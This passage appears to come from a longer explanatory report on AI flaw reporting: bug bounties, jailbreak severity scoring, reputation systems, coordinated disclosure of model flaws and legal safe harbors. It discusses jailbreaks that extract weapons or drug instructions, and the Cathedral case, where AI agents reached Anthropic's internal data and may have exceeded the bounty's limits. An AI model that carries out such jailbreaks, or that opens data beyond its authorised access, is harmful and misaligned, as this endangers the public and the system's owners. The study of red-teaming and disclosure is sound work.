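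Ordinary users won't run 60 questions to test a claim, but many single complaints can add up to evidence. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many reporting systems have had little effect because nobody designed them to combine reports. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) combine reports by comparing a group's share of them with its share of all users. They update the comparison as each report arrives, using a statistical test that allows for repeated checks.

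Suppose Spanish speakers are 20% of the pharmacy's customers but send 35% of the complaints, or 1.75 times their share. They might complain more readily than others. But if they send at most 1.25 times as many complaints per harmful answer as customers in general, they must get harmful answers at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as the average customer. Dai and colleagues tried the method on vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions. It found groups already known to fare worse, using only a fraction of the original data.

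The result depends on the 1.25, which the pharmacy would have to estimate or assume. Reports from bounty hunters would be much harder to use this way, because hunters look wherever they expect to find something.

### How serious is it?

A well-proven flaw can still matter little. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that get its models to help with hacking. Reviewers score how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of task it works on, and how easy it is to discover and to turn into a working attack. The total gives a level from zero to four, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If attackers gain nothing new, reviewers assign level zero without scoring the rest.

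The same jailbreak can therefore change level over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious then, but would score zero today because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

Reviewers may raise a level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, because a single output is dangerous enough to need a response, even if the jailbreak seldom works. DEF CON's panel would have paid at most $50 for such a report, because it was judging whether the model card was accurate. The rule against lowering levels helps prevent reviewers from underestimating a jailbreak, but if the formula overrates one, the developer's staff must still treat it as urgent.

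Mozilla's bounty programme for AI models, 0DIN, automates more of this. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an answer must score at least 70% on a standard test before the programme accepts it for a bounty. A separate score from zero to ten reflects how many models and vendors the jailbreak affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the answers are. Researchers can run the tests before submitting, which should spare reviewers some reports that would fail, but also lets researchers adjust an answer until it passes. At least one of the tests looks for expected details in the text, so an answer could pass without being accurate enough to do harm.

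## How can reputation and pay select good contributors?

The judges at DEF CON could look at every report because there were only 200. A team that gets thousands can save time by looking first at who sent them. A reputation system records how a person's past reports turned out and uses that record to grant or limit access. HackerOne built one because most reports to its programmes were invalid. On average only 19% were valid, according to HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation*, and at Facebook the figure was 4.6%.

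### How a report becomes a score

Everyone on HackerOne starts with 100 points, according to HackerOne's *Reputation*. The sender of a report gains 7 points if the company accepts it, loses 5 if the company closes it as not applicable, and loses 10 if it is spam. An "informative" report, one that is true but needs no fix, doesn't affect the score. A bounty adds another 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with what the programme usually pays.

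This total rewards volume as well as accuracy. Without bounties, someone who is right in half of 200 reports can gain 200 points, while someone who is right in all of 20 gains 140. HackerOne acknowledged the problem in *Expanding Reputation* and added a score called Signal, the average number of points per report. Its *Signal & Impact* compares two people who each have 141 points but have Signals of 4.6 and 2.09. Signal excludes bounties, duplicates and informative reports, and people get a score only once they have more than three closed reports.

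Suppose a newcomer with 100 points sends four reports to the pharmacy. The pharmacy fixes the first and pays a small bounty, which brings the newcomer to 117 points. It rejects the second as not applicable, which lowers the total to 112. It then fixes the third without paying, which raises the total to 119, and rejects the fourth, which lowers it to 114. The newcomer's Signal is (7 − 5 + 7 − 5)/4 = 1. A fifth report would raise Signal to 2.2 if the pharmacy accepted it and lower it to −0.2 if not. After a hundred reports, half fixed and half rejected, one more would change Signal by only about 0.06.

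If a share *p* of someone's reports is accepted and the rest are not applicable, their Signal is 7*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 12*p* − 5. A Signal of 0 therefore means that about 42% of their reports were accepted, 1 means half were, and 3 means two thirds were.

Each HackerOne programme can require researchers to have a minimum Signal, a score based on their reports from the past year. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* gives 0 as the long-standing default, suggests 1 for new programmes, and warns that only a minority of active researchers get above 3. The open-source project Node.js set its minimum at 1 after it received more than 30 reports in a month over the winter holidays, more than its security team could handle.

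People below the minimum get three trial reports to use across all the programmes they don't qualify for. They get all three back as soon as any company accepts one of their reports. Otherwise, they must wait 90 days after the third before they can send more, according to HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions*. Someone whose reports are never accepted can therefore send these programmes only about 12 a year.

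Bugcrowd uses a simpler measure, accuracy, which is valid reports divided by the total of valid and invalid ones. People whose accuracy falls below 50% over 90 days can send only six reports a week to paid programmes, according to Bugcrowd's *Submission Limit*. New accounts have the same weekly limit, and can have only one report awaiting review at a time. An undated Bugcrowd guide lists accuracy above 50% and a recent valid report of at least moderate severity among the conditions for invitations to private programmes. Bugcrowd used to order its review queue by severity alone, but people with the best records now get faster reviews. It keeps the exact criteria for the faster queue secret, which presumably makes them harder to game.

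### Why people send unchecked reports

Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, built a mathematical model of a bounty hunter who has to decide how much time to spend checking. The hunter spends *t* hours searching and finds *D*(*t*) possible vulnerabilities, of which a share *Φ* is real. Then the hunter spends *v* hours checking some of them, discards those that turn out to be false, and reports everything else, including whatever is still unchecked. If each valid report earns a bounty *b* and an hour of the hunter's time is worth *W*, the hunter's payoff is

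*bΦD*(*t*) − *W*(*t* + *v*)

Checking reduces the hunter's payoff without increasing the number of real vulnerabilities the hunter reports, so the hunter's best choice is to check nothing (*v* = 0). With 100 possible vulnerabilities, 20 of them real, and a bounty of $500 for each real one, the hunter earns $10,000 in bounties with or without checking. The company reads 100 reports if the hunter checks nothing and 20 if the hunter checks everything.

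An accuracy threshold changes this by shutting out people who are wrong too often. If at least half of this hunter's reports must be valid, the hunter can send only 20 invalid ones and has to weed out the other 60. That takes 75 checks on average, since one in five checks finds a real vulnerability, and the hunter has no reason to check more than that. Because each find now takes longer to prepare, the hunter may also search less, and the company may then receive fewer valid reports.

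Limiting the hunter to 40 reports would have the same effect in this case. But a limit is harder to get right, because it doesn't depend on how much the hunter finds. In a month with only 30 possible vulnerabilities, the hunter could report them all without checking any. If the limit were ten, the hunter couldn't report all 20 real vulnerabilities even after checking everything, and would have little reason to look for more than ten.

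Laszka and his co-authors proposed deducting money for each invalid report instead. With a $50 deduction, checking a possible vulnerability has an 80% chance of saving the hunter $50, so the check is worth up to $40 of the hunter's time. Hunters who check quickly will therefore check more than those who check slowly, whereas a threshold requires both to reach the same accuracy.

They then put numbers into the model to see how much each rule would improve the company's position, meaning the value of valid reports minus bounties and processing costs:

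| Rule, at its best setting | All hunters check equally well | Some check much more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on reports | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

These percentages come from assumed values, such as a valid report being worth ten times the cost of processing it. The ranking in the second column is more informative, but it also depends on how the two kinds of hunter differ. Laszka and colleagues found that if the bounty is too low, the rules can drive hunters away altogether.

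Money is the only reward in the model, so nobody would look for bugs in a programme that paid nothing. But curl received as many as ten reports a day when it offered no bounty. The model better explains why some AI-assisted reports improved, because automated tools reduce the effort needed to check findings. XBOW, an AI tool for finding vulnerabilities, topped HackerOne's US leaderboard with 285 vulnerabilities. In NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, credits checks that don't rely on a language model's judgment.

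### What selection gains and loses

*Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) has the best data on selection, drawn from more than 480,000 reports sent to Bugcrowd between 2012 and mid-2021. Private programmes, which people can join only by invitation, received half of the reports but 59% of the new vulnerabilities and 66% of the serious ones. The odds that a report described a new vulnerability were 1.8 times as high in a private programme as in a public one. People sending their first report to a private programme had already found an average of 97 vulnerabilities elsewhere, compared with 11 for those starting in a public one.

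Some of this advantage probably comes from having fewer people search the same product, since they send fewer duplicates even if they are no more skilled than anyone else.

The study also followed 86 programmes that began as private and later opened to everyone. Opening brought about 23 more reports a week, of which six described new vulnerabilities, seven were duplicates and about ten were rejected. Each new vulnerability therefore came with nearly three duplicate or rejected reports. Most of the surge faded within three or four weeks. The programmes chose when to open, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, and the data end before AI made reports easy to write. Still, newcomers found more vulnerabilities after selected experts had already examined these programmes.

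Laszka and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which thirty people reviewed a small web application with seven vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, but a random half of the group would together have found them all about 95% of the time. A programme that admits only the three or four people with the best records might miss some vulnerabilities.

HackerOne credits its minimum Signal score and limits on reports with cutting the share of invalid reports from 54% to about 25%. Unlike the model's percentages, this figure comes from real reports, but it is a before-and-after comparison by the company that sells the service. It also leaves out valid reports that people never sent because they had run out of trial reports.

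### Where the scores go wrong

A bad record does little to deter someone who can open a new account. In March 2026, Bugcrowd reported that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. It blamed several groups, including security firms that were apparently sending thin reports from many accounts and using the verdicts to train their AI systems. On HackerOne, someone who opened a hundred new accounts would get 300 trial reports. Both platforms now require proof of identity before anyone can report to a paid programme. Bugcrowd acknowledges that this departs from how bounty platforms have worked, and it lets people who haven't proved their identity report to unpaid programmes. Identity checks make it harder to escape a bad record, but they may put off hobbyists who prefer to stay anonymous.

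Newcomers have no record, even if they are good. If each of a newcomer's reports has an independent 50% chance of acceptance, there is an 88% chance that at least one of three trial reports will be accepted. At curl's 15% confirmation rate, the chance is 39%. Requiring one accepted report out of three therefore lets most careful people through, but it also admits many who are usually wrong and turns away some who would have learned. Even Farley, one of the winners at DEF CON, had his first report returned.

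Scores also favour findings that are likely to be accepted. An accepted report adds the same 7 points before bounties whether the vulnerability is trivial or severe, so the easiest way to keep a high Signal is to look for the same simple mistake on one site after another. Someone investigating a strange and possibly serious problem is more likely to lose 5 points. HackerOne's separate score for severity, Impact, corrects this only for people who have earned more than three bounties. Bugcrowd has had to ban people from using automation to claim common types of finding as soon as a programme launches, before they have shown that the problem does any harm.

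Another gap is that informative reports score zero. If a programme closes reports of real but harmless errors as informative, someone with a high Signal can send hundreds of them without losing a point.

It is also unclear how well a record in web security predicts someone's ability to find model flaws. A person who has sent a hundred accurate reports about login pages can write clear steps and follow a programme's rules, but they may never have had to choose a fair sample of questions or compare a failure rate with a model card. In 2023, OpenAI kept the two kinds of report apart, saying that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they aren't separate bugs that someone can directly fix (TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to $20k for finding security flaws*). The best performers in model tests have included a lawyer and a policy researcher, whom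 a minimum Signal might have excluded. These are anecdotes, but a platform could test the question by comparing people's accuracy on both kinds of report. Until then, it would be safer to keep separate scores. Bugcrowd has similarly matched people's proven skills to the product under test for some invitations.

### What GitHub and OpenAI changed

GitHub first raised its standard of evidence, asking in *Raising the bar* for a working demonstration of harm with every report. It also replaced cash with branded gifts for findings that led to a fix but posed no significant risk. GitHub said that reports showing no real security impact had increased sharply, and that some other programmes had closed entirely.

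On July 27, 2026, it went further and split its bounty in two. Anyone can still report to the public programme, but people without the required Signal get only trial reports. A permanent private programme, open by invitation, pays three to four times as much and promises faster replies. GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) gives the rates:

| Severity | Public | Private | Findings needed for an invitation |
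|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

GitHub says it wants people's earnings to depend on the quality of their reports and no longer on the number. Its conditions for an invitation mostly fit that aim. A single critical finding is enough to qualify, so an excellent newcomer can get in immediately. But seven minor findings also qualify, and someone could collect those by repeating one simple test.

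OpenAI raised its bug bounties in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the middle of the range for medium, high and critical vulnerabilities rose more than fourfold on average. An exceptional finding can earn a base bounty of $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. One bonus multiplies the bounty for a high-quality report. OpenAI's reason is that a reliable demonstration helps engineers write a fix by isolating the bug and showing when an attacker could exploit it.

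In terms of the model by Laszka and his co-authors, a multiplier gives hunters a reason to check their findings, but a weak one if most are false. Suppose a well-demonstrated report earns 20% more, or $100 on a $500 bounty. If only one in five possible vulnerabilities is real, checking one earns an average of $20, while under the $50 deduction for invalid reports it would save an average of $40. With only the multiplier, a hunter could also send unchecked reports and lose nothing. The multiplier should therefore do more to improve good reports than to prevent bad ones.

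OpenAI also introduced a five-tier loyalty scheme in which bonuses grow as people move up. This goes against Maillart and colleagues' advice to recruit new hunters before rewarding existing ones. However, OpenAI keeps adding products, which gives experienced hunters new code to search, and it will set aside bonus money for people who test newly launched features.

GitHub and OpenAI are paying their best contributors more, while curl has stopped paying and Google has stopped accepting reports on its open-source software. All four want to waste less time on bad reports or get more good reports for the time they spend. Staffing may explain the difference. OpenAI's engineers use the company's own models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test fixes, while curl relies on a few maintainers.

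All of these decisions rest on the operators' judgement. GitHub describes its growing queue but doesn't say how many reports were invalid or how many came from people with good records. It also changed pay and access at the same time, so it will be hard to tell which caused any later improvement. The data from Bugcrowd support the general idea that selected people send better reports, but they don't show that a fourfold difference in pay or a loyalty tier makes anyone more careful.

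### Fees, deposits, vouching and credit

Some proposals would make reporters bear part of the cost of a bad report. The computer scientist Stuart Schechter suggested in 2002 that testers pay for the processing of their reports. Laszka and colleagues object that this would stop many people from reporting at all, which they say is why nobody has tried it. Testers would pay the fee for good reports as well as bad ones, and an outsider who has found something serious may reasonably refuse to pay to report it.

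A deposit, like the refundable fee that people suggested for curl, partly answers that objection and works like the deduction in the model. The software company Elastic says a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, so at an assumed $100 an hour, a $75 deposit would roughly cover the cost. If a programme pays $1,000 for a valid report, someone whose reports are valid 5% of the time earns an average of $50 per report and loses $71 in deposits, so sending reports no longer pays. Someone whose reports are valid 80% of the time earns an average of $800 per report and loses $15.

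But at a bounty of $10,000, the careless sender would still profit unless the deposit were over $500, which many good hunters couldn't afford to risk. If the programme pays no bounties, as at curl, even a careful reporter risks losing the deposit with no chance of earning money. A company that keeps the deposits also gains by rejecting valid reports. It could remove that incentive by giving the money to charity, but it would still have to handle the payments and disputes that put Stenberg off the idea.

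Newcomers could skip the trial period, at no cost to them, if a trusted member vouches that they do careful work. But members may vouch for their friends, which would fill the programme with people who resemble its existing members and may search in the same places. The programme could discourage careless vouching by lowering a member's own score when the newcomer sends bad reports, though members might then vouch only for people with established records, who need it least. Keeping trial reports as a second way to join would help people who don't know any members. The Conficker group relied on trust between members, but it wasn't trying to recruit strangers. Apart from that example, the case for vouching rests on reasoning without measurements.

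Programmes can also offer credit without money. Microsoft gives researchers points, badges for accuracy and, if they want it, a place on a public leaderboard. Its accuracy score counts a report as invalid if Microsoft decides not to fix the problem, whereas Bugcrowd counts such a report as valid. In Microsoft's example, a researcher submits ten reports and scores 70%, because one isn't a vulnerability and two describe problems Microsoft won't fix. The same researcher would score at least 90% on Bugcrowd. A volunteer's accuracy badge from Microsoft therefore depends partly on product decisions unrelated to whether the reports were true.

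The main objection to offering credit instead of pay is that it favours people who can afford to do skilled work for free. Organisers can reply that some people already report to unpaid programmes or test models for fun. Offering only credit also removes the prospect of a large payment for a lucky guess, but people still have an incentive to game the system if they can exchange credit for something valuable. Bugcrowd used to give points for reports to unpaid programmes, and people collected them in the hope of being invited to private programmes that did pay. According to Plushcap's *How Bugcrowd sees vulnerability disclosure programs and points*, this led some people to abuse duplicate reports, and Bugcrowd stopped giving points for unpaid work.

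## When, and to whom, should a model flaw be disclosed?

Someone who finds a serious flaw can tell the developer, other developers, the public or nobody. People in software security settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the problem and publishes later on an agreed schedule. This is harder with models because several developers' models may share the flaw, the developers may be unable to fix it completely, and the report may contain dangerous material.

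### How coordinated disclosure works for software

The curl project's disclosure policy sets out the steps for handling a serious vulnerability. The finder reports it privately on HackerOne, where only a few trusted people can read it. The security team investigates and either confirms the claim or explains why it rejects it. The team then writes a fix in a private copy of the code and drafts an advisory listing the affected versions. Up to seven days before the release, it warns the maintainers of Linux distributions, many of which include curl. It adds the fix to the public code no more than 48 hours before the release, because anyone who reads a fix can work out what was wrong. It then announces the vulnerability publicly and later publishes the original report.

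The curl project promises a fix as soon as possible, but many finders also set a deadline and publish the flaw when it passes, whether or not a fix exists. Cattell and colleagues describe 90 days as standard. Without a deadline, a company could keep a finder quiet indefinitely by doing nothing. If the company denies that there is a problem, usually all the finder can do is publish and argue the case.

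The schedule works only if recipients can keep up with the reports, which is harder now that one person with an AI tool can produce dozens at once. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* says the company aims to have people review the reports it sends to other projects and to pace them to suit maintainers. Even so, curl's maintainers, who had signed up for Anthropic's scanner, got 45 findings in a single email.

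### Where models differ

An attack that works on one model often works on others, as Gray Swan's contests showed. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services to report it separately to each organisation. A volunteer might then have to test every model, find each company's contact and follow different rules about publication. The first company to announce a fix might also expose the others to attack.

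Telling more organisations increases the risk of a leak. If each of ten has an independent 5% chance of leaking a report, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Companies that build on the model may also need a warning, but the finder usually can't know who they are. For example, a stranger who jailbreaks the model on another website doesn't know that the pharmacy rents it, although the developer does.

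A finder who waits for a complete fix before publishing may never publish, because a complete fix may not exist. Cattell and colleagues point out that fixing a model may require retraining it, changing its design or redefining its purpose. Often the developer can only make the failure rarer. Suppose the methamphetamine jailbreak works 40% of the time, and a new filter cuts that to 2%. Someone who tries it 50 times still has a 64% chance of getting the recipe at least once. Later retraining may also bring the flaw back. If the model's weights are public, people can keep using old copies that the developer can't change.

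The disclosure schedule used for software flaws can still work when one company runs the model. Cattell and colleagues give the example of Google researchers who got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data, told OpenAI privately, and published 90 days later.

The report itself can also remain dangerous after the flaw is fixed. A test case that triggers a software vulnerability is much less useful to attackers once users have installed the patch, but instructions for making a weapon work just as well after the developer has blocked the jailbreak that produced them. A finder can often send only the input, since the developer can run it again to get the model's answer. However, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that merely generating some kinds of content is illegal in certain jurisdictions whatever the purpose, particularly with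 image and video models.

Other flaws are of no use to an attacker. If the pharmacy's chatbot gives worse answers in Spanish, publishing that fact helps customers, who can check with a pharmacist. Cattell and colleagues argue that people need to know when a model serves their group poorly, so that they can change how they use it. They also want the developer to have a chance to respond, because a report based on a biased sample could damage trust in a sound system. That risk justifies delaying publication to check the claim, but not to wait for a new model.

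### Proposals for a shared process

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure in 2024 to adapt the software disclosure process to models. The reporter submits a set of inputs and outputs and explains how they violate the model card. The developer checks whether the data supports the claim, then whether the behaviour is within the card's scope and contrary to its stated intent. The developer can accept the report, ask for more data or reject it. A reporter who disagrees can appeal to an independent panel.

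Suppose the developer of the pharmacy's model rejects the report about Spanish and says its own records show no difference between the languages. Those records may contain customers' conversations, so the developer can't show them to the reporter. The panel could examine them in confidence and decide who is right without a public fight. If the panel recognised the flaw, the developer would have to start work on it. The examples would then be added to tests that run again on later versions, in case the flaw returns.

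The proposal also makes it harder for developers to avoid reports by leaving a use out of the model card. A "common use" clause would bring a purpose into scope once enough people use the model for it. The panel could also recommend publishing an out-of-scope flaw if the potential harm was serious enough.

Cattell and colleagues expect reporters and developers to settle most cases without the panel, as they do in software. That may be optimistic because, by their own account, claims about bias and safety are harder to judge than claims about code, so there will probably be more disputes. They also set no deadline for publication. Their pilot, the 2024 DEF CON exercise, tested how to judge reports but hardly tested secrecy, because only one developer was involved, its model was open, and the organisers planned to publish all the data.

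*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and co-authors, calls for three changes. Researchers would use standard reports and follow common rules. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover far more than security vulnerabilities and protect researchers from legal action. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone it affects, so volunteers wouldn't have to contact each company themselves.

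Some of this has happened. Longpre and other co-authors built the standard form described in *FLARE-AI*, though they haven't yet shown that it speeds up triage. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* offers legal protection for AI research and lists the 2025 paper among the recommendations it follows. Shared coordination seems to have advanced least. Gray Swan came close when it shared the attacks from its late 2025 contest with developers and government institutes, but it had arranged this with the developers as part of the contest. A hobbyist who finds a jailbreak at home can't count on anyone to pass it on in this way. Public databases of AI incidents and vulnerabilities didn't fill the gap in 2024 because, as Cattell and colleagues noted, they had no process for coordinating disclosure or letting developers reply.

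### Publishing early, keeping quiet or releasing in stages

The best argument for publishing a flaw early is that secrecy keeps it from people who could protect themselves or help fix it, while attackers may find it anyway. In a hypothetical case where attackers have a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw on any given day, they have about a 9% chance of finding it within 90 days. If better tools raise the daily chance to 1%, the 90-day chance rises to about 60%. A 90-day silence may therefore protect people less now that AI can search for weaknesses.

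Anthropic faced this argument over Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use its Mythos model to find vulnerabilities in software. Partners initially had to keep their findings within the programme. According to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, lawmakers in Washington worried that restricting disclosure could hinder wider defence. Anthropic changed the terms in May 2026, and Quartz (2026) reports that partners can now share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they follow responsible-disclosure standards. These vulnerabilities were in software rather than in the model itself, so most could presumably be patched, unlike many model flaws.

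Keeping a flaw secret for a long time is easiest to justify when the flaw could cause grave harm, has no adequate fix and is easy to exploit once explained. An example would be a simple jailbreak that gets weapons instructions from a model whose weights anyone can download. Knowing about it wouldn't help ordinary users protect themselves, and developers could learn about it privately. An expert might find the method anyway, but publishing it would give it to people who couldn't have found it themselves.

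Secrecy causes problems even then. Longpre and Kapoor's group found that researchers who were unsure what they could publish sometimes shared findings only with close contacts, which made the work harder to reproduce and delayed public awareness. A developer could also keep selling a model it knew was dangerous. At least one outside body, such as a government institute, should therefore know about the flaw and be able to challenge the developer's claim that secrecy is still necessary.

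A finder doesn't have to choose between telling everyone everything and telling them nothing. For the methamphetamine jailbreak, a release in stages might look like this:

| Who | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | The exact input, the model version and the failure rate | Immediately |
| Other developers whose models fail | The same input, with results for their own model | As soon as someone has tested their models |
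| The pharmacy and similar customers | Which model has the flaw and what they can do for now | As soon as they can do something useful |
| The public | The kind of flaw, its failure rate and how well the fix works | After the fix, or at the deadline |

The table doesn't include the recipe, and the public might never get the exact input. Gray Swan similarly published only attacks that hadn't worked on the closed models.

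Staged release also has problems. Outsiders can't check a failure rate without the inputs, and a skilled reader may reconstruct the method from a vague description. Whoever chooses the first recipients also gives them an advantage. When Anthropic relaxed Glasswing's terms, the partners included around 50 companies and the Pentagon, and Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reports that partners had asked for the confidentiality. Still, stages with a fixed end date seem the best default for flaws that attackers could use, because the public eventually learns of the problem even if the developer never fixes it. For flaws like the Spanish answers, the finder can publish as soon as someone has checked the evidence.

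### Curl's experiment with openness

Curl is testing early publication for minor vulnerabilities. On October 26, 2026, its maintainers began asking people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub. Reports of high or critical vulnerabilities stay private. Stenberg says that in recent years the team could quickly tell that more than 90% of submissions were below high severity, so the change covers most of the work.

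The main reason was the flood of reports, which had brought the maintainers close to their limit. Handling a report in public takes no less work, but more people can share it. Stenberg also hopes for better fixes. Whenever curl announces vulnerabilities, people with AI tools immediately search the fixes for omissions and the rest of the code for similar mistakes. If they can do this before the release, the maintainers can correct the problems before users install the new version.

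Stenberg acknowledges that attackers get slightly more time to act, which is worse for curl's users. Someone who read a public report on October 27 would have had about six weeks before the release planned for December 9. For a serious vulnerability, the fix is public for at most 48 hours before the release.

Several people warned that a reporter might mistake a serious vulnerability for a minor one and publish it. Stenberg considers this unlikely because reporters almost never understate a problem, which fits curl's long experience of exaggerated reports. But the maintainers could make the same mistake, or an attacker could combine two minor vulnerabilities into something worse.

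*Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) explains curl's public process for assessing suspected vulnerabilities. A maintainer labels each one for assessment, and anyone can comment. The team then grades it as low severity, medium severity or just a bug, and will reconsider if someone makes a convincing objection. The details are public from the start, but the team doesn't send them to the CVE catalogue until the release, perhaps several weeks later. Security tools that rely on the catalogue won't warn users until then, so an attacker who follows curl's GitHub page can learn about a vulnerability well before an ordinary user does.

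Few results are available so far. Stenberg first observed that people often didn't mention security in their report titles, so the maintainers could overlook a vulnerability among ordinary bugs. Stenberg did not say how many outsiders had helped to assess reports or whether they had improved any fixes. The team still had a backlog of confirmed vulnerabilities in early December. A fair test would count the fixes that outsiders corrected before release and any attacks that used a public report.

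Even a good result would apply only to some model flaws. Curl's maintainers can usually fix a minor vulnerability and release the fix within weeks. A developer could try the same approach with errors that don't help attackers, and invite Spanish speakers to check the reports and suggest tests. Curl's experience would be little help in deciding how to disclose a jailbreak that the developer can't fully block.

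### Legal risk and safe harbor

Reporting a flaw can get a researcher into legal trouble even if they tell only the developer. Two US laws cause most of the concern. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a company to sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits over bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted work. Longpre and Kapoor's group say that developers could use either law against people who test models, though they acknowledge that applying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to attacks on models isn't simple.

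In 2022, the US Justice Department said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

Losing an account may be a more common danger. Developers typically forbid jailbreaks in their terms of service and can suspend anyone who breaks those terms. The 2024 paper says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work, and who spent hundreds of dollars on new accounts. The paper keeps most other cases anonymous, so outsiders can't check them, and its evidence about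 fear comes from informal discussions with colleagues. The evidence also leaves out people who were too afraid to start, so it could understate the problem.

Longpre, Kapoor and their co-authors proposed that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, developers would promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow the disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbor, they would promise to make reasonable efforts not to suspend those people's accounts, and to restore accounts suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, and stop testing if they came across other people's data.

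Criminals could also call themselves researchers, but the legal promise protects only those who can show afterwards that they followed the rules. Checking afterwards works for lawsuits but is less convincing for account suspensions, because a false researcher may get weapons instructions before anyone reviews the case. The paper therefore suggests that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse through the access they grant. This would help people with institutional connections more than hobbyists. An independent appeals process would help both groups, but only after a suspension.

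OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to some research on model safety. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued to policymakers that developers were discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening bans. In January 2026, the bounty platform HackerOne (2026) launched a safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt. Customers who adopt it promise to take no legal action, waive some restrictions in their terms of service, and support a researcher if somebody else sues over authorised work. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programmes, but each organisation must choose to add the AI version.

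The table compares these promises with the bounty rules that Anthropic posted in May 2026.

| | 2024 proposal | HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Anthropic's bounty rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lawsuit over good-faith research | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the rules |
| Who judges good faith | Not the company alone | Both sides, guided by common practice | Anthropic |
| Jailbreaks and other model behaviour | Covered | Covered | Outside the programme |
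| Protection from account suspension | Yes, with appeals | Not among the listed promises | Not promised |

In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues singled out Anthropic and Meta for reserving "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith. Anthropic's rules still contained those words two years later. The company says it will generally presume good faith if people follow the rules, and it invites reports of jailbreaks by email. It supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation first. Careful researchers probably have little to fear from these rules, but the protection is weakest when they need it most, in a dispute with the company.

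### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

Such a dispute became public in October 2026. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, tested Anthropic's defences under the AI company's bug bounty. A volunteer could face the same disagreement over what the rules allow, although Cathedral's testing wasn't volunteer work and targeted business systems rather than a model.

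*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports Cathedral's claim that its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. The agents got in through vulnerabilities in business software made by other companies. In a draft report reviewed by the Washington Post, Cathedral called this a wake-up call for every American company. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统*, 2026), Cathedral also said it had followed best practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

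Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic account records. It said the researchers had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights, and had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access that day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

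Both companies could be partly right, because a finding can be true and important even if the people who made it broke the rules. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

Under the May version of those rules, testers may do only what is needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. They must not open communications or other data except by accident, and must report any data they do see. To prove that salary records are accessible, a tester might need to see one record, or only the name of a folder. An AI agent could open hundreds of files before anyone stopped it, and it isn't clear whether that would count as an accident. Comparing the agents' logs with what Cathedral told Anthropic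 could settle much of the argument about disclosure.

It is less clear whether Cathedral had permission to get in through the other companies' software. Anthropic's separate disclosure policy excludes systems that third parties own or run. Its bounty rules don't repeat that exclusion and even mention a possible $100 award for vulnerabilities that a third party fixes, but they describe the research as testing "Anthropic's systems". In any case, Anthropic can't normally give permission to break into a supplier's product. HackerOne's AI safe harbor likewise covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls.

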